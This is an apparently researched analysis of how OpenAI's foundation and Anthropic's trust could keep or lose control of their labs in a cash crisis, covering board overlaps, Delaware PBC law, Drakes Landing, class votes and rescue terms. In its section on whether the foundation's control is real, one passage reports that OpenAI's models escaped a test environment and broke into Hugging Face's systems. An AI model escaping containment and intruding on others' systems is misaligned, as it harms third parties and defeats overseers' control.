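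Later that month the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2021, to its board. The foundation says he is a non-voting observer on the company's board and a member of the safety committee. His appointment gave the foundation the second separate director that the attorneys general had required, leaving nine of its eleven directors on both boards.

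In the takeover above, the nine could approve the merger as directors of the company and then consent to it as directors of the foundation. As company directors, they would balance the mission against the stockholders' financial interests, except on safety and security, while as foundation directors they would owe their duties to the foundation, its mission and the public. But they would have heard the same presentations in both roles, perhaps from the same bankers, and would have spent weeks negotiating the deal they then had to judge for the foundation. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the foundation's board has its own lawyers.

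The attorneys general tried to reduce the problem by requiring annual training for directors who serve on both boards, which the company's own chief compliance officer provides with outside counsel. Kolter and Christiano are a better protection. As observers at the company's board meetings, they would probably learn of an offer early and could ask for independent advice. But they could not outvote the other nine directors, and if those nine stepped aside because of their conflicting roles, the two of them would have to decide the company's future alone.

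Several directors also have business ties to OpenAI or its market; Not For Private Gain counted six among the ten serving before Christiano's appointment. Altman has invested in OpenAI's partners and suppliers. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, a major customer, and Vélez and Vince also run companies that are customers. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. These ties need not distort anyone's judgment in normal times. But in a distressed sale, customers would worry about losing service and data-centre investors about losing tenants. Some directors could therefore have their own reasons to prefer one rescuer to another.

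OpenAI says it chose to have most directors serve on both boards to avoid "fragmented governance" and so that the mission and the business would advance together. That could help in a crisis, because two boards with different members might argue while the company ran out of money. But boards with mostly the same members provide little independent review.

### The foundation's own conflict of interest

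The foundation would have a conflict of interest even if its directors sat on no other board. It funds its grants from its stake in the company, and it has committed $25 billion to health research and to making society more resilient to AI. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) explains that the more the company succeeds, the more money the foundation will have available for grants. OpenAI presents this link as an advantage, but it also means that a safety decision that lowers the share price leaves the foundation with less money for its own programmes.

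Not For Private Gain warns in particular that the warrant, which rewards a tenfold rise in the share price, could bias the foundation towards speed when the public would benefit from caution. In a cash shortage, the stock the foundation already holds would be a more important source of bias. At a $300 billion valuation, its 22.3% stake would be worth about $67 billion. If the foundation refused the merger and the company collapsed, the stake would probably become worthless.

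The actual payment could be lower. The charter also authorises about 5.5 billion shares of preferred stock, and holders of such stock often recover their investment before common stockholders receive anything. If OpenAI's preferred stock works this way, investors who paid high prices in 2026 could take much of the money from a cheap sale. The foundation might then hold out for a better offer, and it could say it was defending the mission even if its main objection was the price.

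The conflict is hard to remove because both choices could serve a charitable purpose. Some foundation directors could believe that $67 billion for medical research and AI safety would do more good than control of a failing company. Others could believe that the foundation exists to govern the technology, and that no sum would make up for passing it to an owner with no duty to the public. The mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) benefits all of humanity, does not settle which view is right.

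The foundation could reduce the conflict by selling stock while the price is high and investing the money elsewhere. Its grants would then depend less on OpenAI, and it would have cash to put into a rescue. But it would also have fewer votes to cast against a merger or the removal of a director. The foundation may also lose stock to the US government. OpenAI has proposed that AI companies give the government a 5% stake, and Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not clarified whether it would issue new stock for this or take the stock from existing holders, who include the foundation.

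### Is the foundation's control real?

The strongest critics objected to the recapitalisation as a whole. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called it "impermissible" on the day OpenAI announced it, saying it subordinated the nonprofit to the business. Fortune reported that Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, saw the changes as a sign that OpenAI was putting profits ahead of product safety. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the two boards as virtually identical and their members as largely deferring to Altman.

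Not For Private Gain made a more limited argument that bears more directly on a sale. It called the final terms a substantial improvement on the 2024 proposal and the approval rights over safety significant. But it argued that if the directors on both boards were loyal mainly to the company, the foundation's power to appoint and dismiss them would be "effectively meaningless". The power would then mainly strengthen those directors against large stockholders such as Microsoft.

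A year later the group found that the foundation had little capacity of its own. By September 2026 it had not appointed a chief executive, and there was no public sign of any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Taylor had testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. It is not publicly known whether the safety committee had learned of the earlier warning signs. A foundation without its own analysts would find it even harder to assess a complicated rescue in three weeks.

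OpenAI rejects this picture. Before the terms were final, its lawyers told California's attorney general in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the critics had "serious misconceptions" about its charitable commitment. After the recapitalisation, Taylor wrote that the structure kept the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. The attorneys general also defended the result, though they did not go that far. Kathy Jennings of Delaware had hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the transaction. She emphasised that the original plan would have removed the nonprofit from oversight of the business, and that the final one kept the nonprofit in control and gave safety priority, according to the Delaware Department of Justice.

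Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, takes a position between the two. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protected the mission better than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mainly have handed out grants. But Aprill added that, with so many directors sitting on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

Some campaigners who doubt OpenAI's commitment have also warned investors that the foundation might use its power. Bracy belongs to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 organisations that asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to make OpenAI disclose the risks of its structure before a flotation. Bracy argues that the foundation has a legal duty to put its mission above the share price, so its decisions could cost stockholders money at any time. This is compatible with the complaint that control is nominal, because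 the foundation has the power and the dispute is over whether the people who run it would use it.

The documents support the attorneys general's view that this power exists, and it should be enough to stop an unwelcome outsider. The critics have the stronger argument when the company's own directors prefer the buyer. The two model delays are the best public evidence that the foundation will act against the company's commercial interests, but neither put the company's survival at risk. Refusing a rescue would cost far more, and nine of the eleven people deciding would also be responsible for the company that needed the money.

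### How this differs from Anthropic

OpenAI's foundation can refuse a sale by itself, but it would probably lose tens of billions of dollars if its refusal led to the company's collapse. Anthropic's trustees have no grants to protect and would lose no money if Anthropic failed. That should make it easier for them to resist a bad offer, though they can do so only through the directors they choose.

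The two controllers also answer to different people. Those who can sue Anthropic's trustees would probably be under pressure to accept a rescue themselves. The OpenAI foundation's directors answer to state attorneys general, who own no stock and could challenge a sale that the directors wanted. A buyer favoured by both the board and management could therefore face an outside opponent at OpenAI that it would not face at Anthropic.

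## A negotiated sale: what directors must weigh and who votes

A lab that cannot raise enough money may still be worth a great deal to another company. While the lab is solvent, its board can look for a buyer, and the trust or foundation that chose the directors has to rely largely on their judgment. Delaware law gives the directors of a PBC unusual freedom to choose between buyers. Stockholders hold almost all the power to vote on that choice or challenge it in court.

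### What the statute asks of directors

Delaware's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* (sections 361 to 368 of its corporation law) applies only to PBCs. General company law still applies except where these sections change it, so selling a lab involves most of the same steps as selling any other company. One exception is that a nonprofit without stock cannot merge with a PBC, so it could rescue a lab only by buying its shares or assets.

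The main difference is section 365, which requires directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the public benefit. It does not rank the three or limit how much of one the directors may give up for another. In a sale, the highest price best serves stockholders' financial interests. Employees and customers might prefer a buyer that would keep the service running, and directors weighing a mission like Anthropic's might favour one with strong security and a record of delaying unsafe models.

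Section 365 also protects directors by treating an informed, disinterested decision as meeting their duties to the company and its stockholders, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it. Owning the company's stock does not by itself make a director conflicted. This matters at Anthropic, where two directors are co-founders and, according to Lichtenberg, each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. A job offer from a bidder would be a more serious problem.

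Even directors who made no attempt to balance the three interests would rarely have to pay damages. Many companies' charters excuse directors from damages unless they acted disloyally or in bad faith. Under section 365, if there was no conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith for this purpose unless the company's charter sets a stricter rule.

### Who can sue over the balance

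Under section 367, stockholders can sue over the balancing duty only if they hold, individually or together, at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. At Anthropic's flotation price of $83, that is about 24,100 shares. OpenAI is not yet listed, so its investors would need the full 2%, worth about $17 billion at its March 2026 valuation. A flotation would lower the threshold to $2 million.

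Under this rule, Anthropic's trust appears unable to bring this kind of suit by itself, because it owns only one share with no economic value. OpenAI's foundation, with an estimated 22.3% of the company, easily qualifies. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund might also qualify, since Lichtenberg reports that the company put about 5% of its stock there, but a fund that Anthropic created is unlikely to sue Anthropic's board.

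Members of the public cannot sue, and they may not learn much about how the company is pursuing its public benefit. A PBC must report on its mission at least every two years, but only to its stockholders. A lab with three months of cash could be sold between two reports.

### The duty to seek the best price

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company have much less freedom once they decide to sell control. Under the *Revlon* doctrine, named after a 1986 ruling on the cosmetics company, they must seek the best price reasonably available for the stockholders. As the former Delaware chief justice Leo Strine put it, "Dollars for stockholders is the only end that may be considered". Directors can prefer a lower bid if they doubt that the higher bidder will pay, but not because the lower bidder would be a more responsible owner.

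In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, Vice Chancellor Cook (2026) quoted Strine when deciding for the first time whether this duty binds a PBC. The case concerned MPower Financing, which lends to international students in the United States. Its loan agreements required it to hold at least $17 million in cash on 31 January 2025, and it had tried and failed to raise new equity.

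Two investment funds had already lent MPower nearly $109 million and owned about a quarter of its stock. One day before the deadline, they offered $20 million and asked for the right to convert their existing loans into shares. The final conversion price was $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in the last funding round. Conversion at that price would give the funds nearly 85% of the company.

A committee of three independent directors examined the offer with their own lawyers and a financial adviser, who looked for alternatives that would dilute the other stockholders less. Outside investors had nine days to propose terms. Owners of more than half the stock asked for a vote, and the chief executive and one of the company's lawyers recommended one, but the committee approved the deal without it. The funds also gained the right to appoint seven directors and to veto a merger or a bankruptcy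 filing.

Stockholders with nearly 30% of the company sued, arguing that the committee should have searched harder for a better deal. The court dismissed the case in July 2026. It held that PBC directors have no duty to put price above everything else, because the statute requires them to weigh two other interests as well. The stockholders had accepted that the committee was disinterested, and their complaint about the committee's research concerned only the price, but the court said they needed to address all three interests. They also could not argue that the deal was a complete waste, since the company had received money it badly needed.

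The ruling also helps buyers. Stockholders often sue the buyer for helping directors breach their duties, but Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) explains that this claim fails if the statute treats the directors as having met those duties. A company bidding for a lab would therefore want the lab's board to follow a careful process, even if that took longer.

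### What the courts have not decided

The reasoning in the MPower case suggests that a PBC board could accept a lower bid for the sake of its mission, but no bidder for MPower offered less money in return for stronger commitments to students. The Court of Chancery, which decided the case, is a trial court, so the Delaware Supreme Court could take a different view.

It is also unclear how closely judges would examine such a choice. In an ordinary sale of control, they ask whether the directors acted reasonably, which is a stricter test than the one for everyday business decisions. Cook suggested that a version of this test, "PBC enhanced scrutiny", might apply to how directors balance the three interests, but did not decide the question. The ruling also left open whether directors must do reasonable research to count as informed, or need only avoid gross negligence.

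In a 2014 article that Cook cites, Frederick Alexander and colleagues suggested that a court might instead closely examine whether the directors obtained as much total value as they could, then leave them free to divide it between stockholders and the public. A board could then justify taking less money in return for safety commitments, but it could not use its mission to excuse a careless search for buyers.

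The contrast with ordinary companies may be smaller in court. Delaware amended another part of its company law in 2025 to protect some deals that disinterested directors approve in good faith and without gross negligence. Law360 explains that the amendment could also protect sales of control by ordinary companies. Their directors would still have a duty to seek the best price, but stockholders might find it hard to sue them for failing to do so.

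### The votes each kind of sale needs

Directors can negotiate a sale but usually cannot complete it alone. The Delaware Courts explain in an opinion on the technology company Stream TV that, under the older common law, directors of a solvent company had no authority to transfer all its assets. Section 271 now lets them sell all or substantially all of the assets if stockholders with a majority of the votes agree. A merger normally needs the same majority.

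| Decision | Board approval | General stockholder vote | Separate vote for a control share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merger | Yes | Majority | Only if the charter gives one |
| Sale of substantially all assets | Yes | Majority | Only if the charter gives one |
| Sale of a smaller part of the assets | Yes | None | Only if the charter gives one |
| Charter amendment that removes the mission | Yes | Majority, unless the charter requires more | If it harms the powers of that class, or if the charter gives one |

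Section 271 sets no percentage for "substantially all". A lab that sold one model and kept its other models, staff and customers could argue that it needed no vote. If it sold every model and kept only its offices and some contracts, that argument would be much weaker.

PBC stockholders once had more protection against losing the mission, because Delaware required a two-thirds vote for amendments that removed the public benefit and for mergers that turned PBC stock into shares of an ordinary company. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still had the section on votes for "certain amendments and mergers", and a guide hosted by the Association of American Law Schools (AALS, 2021) has an appendix on when it required two-thirds. Delaware repealed the requirement in 2020, so a simple majority is now enough unless the charter requires more.

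Because of the repeal, Anthropic's founders can use their 50.1% of the vote to approve a merger in which stockholders receive shares of an ordinary technology company. Under a two-thirds rule, they would also have needed about a third of the Class A votes.

The founders keep that vote even if several of them leave. According to Lichtenberg, they lose it only after the Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven as members for 90 days. If a rival hired five of them during a cash crisis, the remaining two could still have time to complete a sale using the founders' votes.

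### How a merger can avoid a class vote

Delaware law gives a class of shareholders its own vote on a charter amendment that would harm it, but this right does not extend to mergers, which come under a different section. Courts treat the two sections as independent, so a company can sometimes use a merger to remove rights that it could not remove by amendment.

Avatex, a company in poor financial health, tried this in 1998. It created a subsidiary and planned to merge into it while keeping the Avatex name. The merger would have replaced the old charter, including the preferred stockholders' special rights, and converted their shares into about 73% of the new company's common stock. Avatex did not plan to give them a class vote, although some of them argued that their stock held all of the company's remaining value.

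Avatex's charter required two-thirds of one group of preferred stockholders to agree to any harmful "amendment, alteration or repeal, whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". In *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp*, Chief Justice Veasey (1998) held that the words "by merger, consolidation or otherwise" gave them a vote. In an earlier case about the merger of Time and Warner, the charter had no such phrase, and the preferred stockholders had no class vote even though both sides accepted that the merger would harm them.

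A later case shows how a company can use this gap to raise money. Juniper Financial planned a merger that would let it raise $50 million from the Canadian bank CIBC. According to the Delaware Courts opinion, the deal would cut the junior preferred stockholders' share of the company from about 29% to 7% without their approval. They tried to stop it in 2002 and lost. Business Law Today cites the case as a warning to investors whose protections do not mention mergers.

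Veasey also explained how courts would read different charter clauses. If a clause mentions only amendments, the class has no vote in a merger. Adding "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise" gives the class a vote when a merger removes its rights and harms it. A clause that gives the class a vote on every merger is broader still. Courts will not assume a special right exists, so the charter has to state it clearly.

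A control share may need the broadest class-vote clause. The Avatex investors accepted that they would have had no class vote if the merger had paid them cash for their shares. Cash at least gives holders of ordinary preferred stock something of value. But a buyer could offer a dollar for a control share with no economic rights and argue that its holder had been fully paid.

### Testing Class T and Class N

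Class T, as Anthropic's registration statement describes it, does not give the trust a vote on every merger. The pre-flotation rule that loops found against converting Class T without the trust's consent might not help either, because a merger that cancelled the share for a dollar would not clearly be a conversion.

If the current charter protects Class T only against amendments, a merger could probably remove the share without the trust's consent. Adding the Avatex phrase would make this harder, though the buyer could still try the argument about cash. A buyer could also leave the share in place and buy Anthropic's models and contracts. The trust would still control the majority of Anthropic's board, but the company would hold the sale proceeds instead of its models.

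The trust's directors could still block either deal in a board vote, so a class vote would matter most if one of them supported the deal. It could also matter if the founders and employees overruled the trust, using the power Mowshowitz found in the filing, unless that power also covered the class vote.

OpenAI's foundation has better protection, because its approval rights under the agreement with California cover both mergers and sales of material assets. "Material" is a lower threshold than "substantially all", so the foundation could have approval rights over some sales that ordinary stockholders don't vote on. The foundation would be safest if all these approval rights were in the charter, because the agreement is a promise to California, and Delaware law requires the special rights of stock to come from the charter.

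### Two bids for the same lab

Suppose a solvent lab has three months of cash left and receives two offers for all its stock. The first buyer would pay $200 billion but makes no promises about safety. The second would pay $170 billion, keep an independent committee with the power to delay new models, and fund outside safety tests for five years. Both would take over the lab's debts and could complete the purchase before the cash runs out.

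An ordinary company's board would have to prefer the $200 billion bid, but a PBC's board could choose either. An investor with 2% of the stock would receive $3.4 billion from the lower bid instead of $4 billion, but the public would lose the promised protections if the board chose the higher one.

The directors would have to decide whether the second buyer's promises were worth $30 billion. After the sale, the buyer would own the company it had made those promises to, and could release itself from them. To prevent this, the board could give an outside body, such as the trust or the foundation, a contractual right to enforce the promises, and could also ask for a large payment if the buyer closed the committee early.

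Reed Smith, a law firm, advises PBC boards to keep a clear record of how they weighed all three interests. In this example, the directors could record what they knew about each buyer's security, why they believed the promises would last, and how they weighed that benefit against the lower price. If the minutes covered only the money, either choice would be harder to defend.

**If the board chose $170 billion**, investors would have a strong reason to sue and could afford good lawyers. But the lab would receive far too much for them to call the sale a waste, and after *Drakes Landing* they could not rely only on the price. Their best chance would be to find a conflict of interest, such as a director who had invested in the second buyer. Being appointed by the trust or foundation would not by itself make a director conflicted. In *Drakes Landing*, Cook noted that this is true even of directors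 appointed by a party to the deal.

Investors could also try to vote the deal down. At a lab with no controlling stockholder, they could block the merger and hope that the first buyer was still interested. At Anthropic, the founders could approve the lower bid over the objections of every Class A holder. OpenAI's foundation would need holders of roughly another 28% of the shares to vote with it, so Microsoft and employees could decide the result.

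If the board chose the $200 billion offer, the people most worried about safety would probably have no right to sue, and most of those who could sue would be better off for it. A few stockholders might still object. At Anthropic, an employee or campaign group with $2 million of stock could sue, arguing that the directors never considered how the buyer would use the models.

That case would be difficult even with good evidence. If a complaint must show that the directors were badly informed about all three interests, proof that they ignored safety might not be enough. Timing would also be a problem. MPower's stockholders sued more than four months after the company signed its deal, and the court refused to speed up their case. A lab with three months of cash would have been sold or run out of money by then.

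OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trustees have better options than suing. The foundation could refuse to consent to the sale, and the trustees could replace their directors before the company signed. The safety and security clause in OpenAI's charter might limit its directors' freedom to choose the higher bid, unless they treated the choice of buyer as a business decision.

### How Allbirds gave up its mission

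Allbirds, a PBC that made wool sneakers, named environmental conservation as its public benefit. It went public in 2021 at a valuation of more than $4 billion. In March 2026 it agreed to sell its brand and footwear business for about $39 million, according to Bloomberg's *Allbirds to Wind Down After Selling Assets for Just $39 Million* (2026). The company had been losing money on shoes and told stockholders it could not keep operating the business.

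Bloomberg reported that Allbirds would close, but the company soon found another use for its stock market listing. According to Allbirds' *Schedule 14A* (2026), the document it sent to stockholders before the vote, it planned to change its name and invest in computing equipment, including AI chips. It arranged to borrow up to $50 million through notes that lenders could convert into stock. It had already bought some Nvidia chips and leased them to another company for about $2.75 million over three years.

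The board then asked stockholders to remove environmental conservation from the charter. It explained that the sale agreement barred the company from competing in footwear and that the new business would be less focused on the environment. A PBC must name at least one public benefit, so a company that removes its only stated benefit gives up its PBC status.

The sale of the footwear business needed a majority, while the charter amendment needed two-thirds of the voting power. The two-thirds threshold, which Delaware law no longer required, gave Allbirds' mission little protection. Class B shares had ten votes each, so their holders had about 80% of the total and could have passed both proposals without any Class A votes. Quartr's *Allbirds (BIRD) Proxy filing summary* records that all the proposals passed in June 2026.

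Neither proposal depended on the other, so stockholders could have approved the sale and kept the environmental purpose. But that purpose would then have applied to a company that leased out chips. The shoe business it was written for was already being sold when stockholders voted on the purpose, and Allbirds' charter did not bind the buyer.

A lab could lose its mission by selling its models first and changing its charter later. OpenAI would need its foundation's approval for both steps. At Anthropic, the board and the founders could approve the sale. They could then remove the mission unless the charter requires a larger vote or the trust's consent.

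## Rescue investment and the limits of non-voting and capped stakes

A lab that wanted to stay independent would look for an investor before a buyer. New investment keeps the company running and leaves the trust or foundation with its control share. But the worse the lab's finances, the more an investor can ask for besides stock, and the board can grant much of it without anyone else's consent.

### What a rescuer can ask for

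Some requests protect the rescuer's money. Senior preferred stock pays its holder an agreed sum before common stockholders receive anything. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for stock at a set price. The lender can convert the note to share in the gains if the company recovers, or claim repayment as a creditor if it fails.

A rescuer may also want board seats, vetoes over major decisions or changes to the charter. Delaware law and the company's governing documents determine which of these the board can grant by itself.

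| What the rescuer wants | Can the board agree alone? |
| --- | --- |
| New common stock | Usually, if the charter already authorises enough shares |
| Senior preferred stock | Only if the charter authorises it or lets the board set its terms |
| Convertible notes | Usually, if the charter authorises enough shares for the conversion |
| A seat on the board | No, at either lab, though the board can offer a non-voting observer's seat |
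| A veto over company decisions | Yes, by contract, if it does not conflict with the charter |
| A change to the charter or the control share | No |

At Anthropic, a rescuer's board candidate would need the support of the trust or, ordinarily, the founders. At OpenAI, the foundation would have to appoint the candidate, and it must also approve most new stock with voting rights over directors. A board observer can hear the directors' discussions but cannot vote. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board from late 2023 until July 2024.

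Preferred stock can weaken a controller without changing its control share. Suppose a rescuer pays $20 billion for preferred stock that returns twice its investment before common stockholders receive anything. If the lab is later sold for $50 billion after debts, the rescuer takes $40 billion and the common stockholders share $10 billion. A holder with the OpenAI Foundation's estimated 22.3% of the common stock would receive about $2.2 billion. The foundation would still choose the directors, but it would have little money left to make grants. The rescuer would have little reason to hold out for a price much above $40 billion.

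Anthropic must also follow Nasdaq's rules, which normally require a stockholder vote before a listed company privately sells new shares equal to 20% or more of its existing stock at a discount to the market price. At Anthropic's flotation price, 20% of its stock was worth more than $200 billion, far more than a typical private investment. If the share price fell by 90%, a rescue of about $22 billion would reach the threshold. Nasdaq can waive the vote if the delay would seriously endanger the company's survival, so stockholders could lose their say in an emergency, when the terms would be worst for them.

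### Vetoes by contract

In 2014, the day before the investment bank Moelis & Company went public, it signed an agreement requiring the approval of its founder, Ken Moelis, for 18 kinds of decision. These covered most of what a board does, including borrowing, issuing stock and appointing senior officers. A pension fund that owned shares sued, and in February 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery struck down the approval rights in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*. Delaware law leaves management to the board unless the charter provides otherwise, and the company had put the founder's rights in a contract.

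Delaware's legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18) to the state's company law, effective August 2024. A company can now promise a current or future stockholder that it will not take certain actions without that stockholder's consent. The board decides what the company receives in return, and the other stockholders have no automatic right to vote on the agreement. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling because the pension fund had sued too late, so the statute now matters more than the ruling.

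Many law professors opposed the change because it lets a board sign agreements that give one investor lasting power over the board's decisions. Supporters replied that investors had relied on such agreements for years, and that companies would find it harder to raise money without them. The supporters' argument is strongest in a rescue, since someone putting billions into a failing company has good reason to want a say in how the money is spent. But the board of a company about to run out of cash is in a weak position to refuse an unreasonable veto.

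Under the statute, a company cannot enforce or honour a term in these contracts that conflicts with its charter, so a rescuer could not use such a contract to take over the Anthropic trust's right to elect directors. The statute also preserves directors' duties to the company when they decide whether to sign, and stockholders can sue if directors breach those duties.

A rescuer could still leave the trust with much less to control. Suppose Anthropic promised an investor that it would not replace its chief executive, cut its computing budget or delay a finished model by more than 30 days without the investor's consent. The trust could then replace four directors, but the contract would still bind the company. If the new board delayed a dangerous model for more than 30 days without consent, the investor could sue for damages or ask a court to enforce the promise.

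The same veto over delays would be weaker at OpenAI, whose charter requires directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions. A contract that forced them to release an unsafe model would probably conflict with that clause. The investor could avoid the conflict by asking for a veto over the budget instead, because budget decisions would rarely look like safety decisions.

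### Amazon's and Google's stakes

Anthropic has already raised roughly $51 billion from Amazon and Google without giving them ordinary votes. After the flotation, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting Class N stock (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). At $83 a share, Amazon's stake was worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. Google bought some of its shares in a $26 billion private sale alongside the flotation. Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC also took part in that sale, and all the shares sold in it were Class N, according to Zinner.

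If Class N carried ordinary votes, Amazon and Google would be among the most powerful voters at Anthropic's annual meeting. They still could not outvote the founders, whose Class F share keeps everyone else below half of the general vote.

Under Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), non-voting Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated third party. Amazon therefore cannot gain votes by moving its shares to a subsidiary, but it can create a large voting shareholder by selling them to an outside buyer. A single buyer that took Amazon's whole stake and ended up with a fifth of the Class A shares would have about 10% of the general vote. That would rise to about 20% if the founders could not agree and their share of the vote followed the Class A vote.

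Amazon and Google also have some voting power now, because Delaware law gives even non-voting stock a class vote on charter amendments that would harm that class. The two companies probably own most of the Class N stock, so a rescuer that wanted Anthropic to amend its charter so that Class N never converted would probably need their votes.

Neither company holds only stock in Anthropic. Amazon still has convertible notes from its earlier investments, and converting them all would raise its stake to 23.6%. According to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), the notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share. The shares they could become were worth about $128 billion at the flotation price, while the conversion prices suggest that the debt itself is only about $3 billion to $8 billion. Amazon would prefer repayment to conversion only if Anthropic's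 share price fell by more than 90%, but it would then be a creditor as well as a shareholder.

Limits on ownership can also push investors towards debt. Amazon can convert its notes into shares only while its stake is at or below 12%, and Lichtenberg reports that Amazon chose not to waive this cap for the flotation. The prospectus already puts Amazon's stake at 14.6%, so the notes probably measure it differently. Google's agreement to buy shares had a similar limit. *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that if the purchase would have taken Google past an ownership threshold, Google would have bought fewer shares and provided the rest of the money through a note. Such a limit keeps an investor's shareholding down, but if the company fails, noteholders are normally repaid before any shareholder.

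### What a shareholder without votes can still do

Microsoft bought $150 million of non-voting Apple stock in 1997, when Apple was close to running out of money. Lichtenberg compares that rescue with Anthropic's arrangement. As part of the deal, Microsoft agreed to keep making Office for Apple's computers for five years, and Apple made Microsoft's browser the default on them. Apple needed Office, so Microsoft had influence over Apple that did not depend on owning its stock.

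Class N stock has no votes, but this does not reduce Anthropic's dependence on its investors for computing power and sales. Amazon and Google supply much of its computing power, and their cloud marketplaces, together with Microsoft's, brought in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. These marketplaces collect payment from customers and keep a fee. Anthropic warns that cloud providers may prioritize their own computing needs or those of other customers, including Anthropic's competitors.

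The partners can also hold back money. Nolan (2026) reported that Google committed up to $40 billion in April 2026, with $10 billion available immediately and the other $30 billion dependent on milestones. Rijo found in the contracts that Google could tie this money to revenue targets, which Anthropic has blacked out in the public copies. After Google's purchase at the flotation, $10 billion of the conditional money remained. AMD promised up to $5 billion as Anthropic received and installed its chips, and has paid half of it.

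Money with such conditions is most likely to be unavailable when a lab needs it. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Much of that cost came from capacity the company had committed to in advance. If revenue had been half as large, the same costs would have exceeded it. Anthropic could then have missed Google's revenue targets just as it began to need Google's money. The contract would already have let Google withhold that money, so Google could have offered to pay in return for new terms without threatening anyone.

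Anthropic is far from that position. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the flotation and private sale, while about $70.7 billion of its commitments fell due in the twelve months after September 2026. Zinner also cautions that suppliers' contractual rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

Amazon and Google own so much of Anthropic's stock that they have good reasons not to harm the company, but these reasons would weaken as the share price fell. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, which is less than Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth at the flotation. If the share price fell by 90%, that stake would be worth about $16 billion, and Amazon would have far more to lose as a supplier than as a shareholder. Amazon might also see a chance to obtain technology for its own Nova models, which compete with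 Claude.

Lina Khan opened an inquiry into these partnerships when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission. She told Axios in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. The filing supports at least part of her concern, since Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as investors, customers, distributors and competitors all at once. Non-voting stock prevents a partner from using its shares to elect directors or approve a merger, so a partner that wanted to influence a rescue would probably find its contracts more useful.

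### The sale of FTX's shares

An insolvent shareholder has already sold a large block of Anthropic's stock. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its affiliates invested about $500 million in Anthropic before FTX collapsed in November 2022. Two years later, Anthropic was still raising money normally, and FTX's bankruptcy estate had sold all its Anthropic shares to repay creditors.

*Anthropic's S-1*, published by Augment, a marketplace for private-company shares, puts the stake at roughly 8% and the price at a reported $884 million. That sum covers only the first sales, in March 2024, when the estate agreed to sell about two-thirds of its shares at $30 each. It sold the rest later that year, bringing the total to about $1.3 billion. The largest buyer in March, an investment company owned by the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, paid about $500 million. The trading firm Jane Street,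 the Ford Foundation and funds managed by Fidelity bought smaller amounts.

CNBC reported at the time that the shares had no voting rights and that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer on national security grounds. The company could therefore influence who bought its stock, even though the bankrupt seller needed the money and a court had to approve the sale. The sale left Anthropic's charter, board and trust unchanged because the estate was selling shares in the company and had no claim on its assets.

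A similar sale could have a different result now. If a bankrupt investor sold Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares would generally become voting stock. The buyer could also sell them on the stock market, where Anthropic has much less influence over who owns its shares. The founders would keep their majority, but the company might have a large new voting shareholder with no commercial reason to stay on good terms with it.

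### OpenAI's capped returns

OpenAI once used a different limit, a cap on investors' returns. When it set up its for-profit business in 2019, it set the cap at 100 times the investment for the first investors and said that later investors would have lower caps. Under the 100-times cap, an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have earned $1.5 billion, the remaining $500 million would have gone to the nonprofit.

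The cap was meant for a company that became extraordinarily profitable. It would not have affected how investors divided what was left of a failed company, because investors who lose money don't reach a cap. But it could have made a failing company harder to rescue. Suppose a lab needs $10 billion, and an investor sees an 80% chance of losing it all, a 15% chance of getting back five times the money and a 5% chance of getting back forty times.

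| Limit on the investor's return | Average payout on $10 billion |
| --- | --- |
| No cap | $27.5 billion |
| Ten times the investment | $12.5 billion |
| Five times the investment | $10 billion |

An investor with an 80% chance of losing everything would have no expected profit if returns were capped at five times the investment. Investors in riskier labs depend more on the unlikely, very large returns that a cap rules out. The board might then have to offer a rescuer other terms, such as preferred stock or vetoes, which would give it more power than a larger share of the profits would.

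The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI planned to raise the caps by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a $1 billion cap would pass $6 billion after ten years. OpenAI removed the caps in its October 2025 recapitalisation.

### Money that depended on a restructuring

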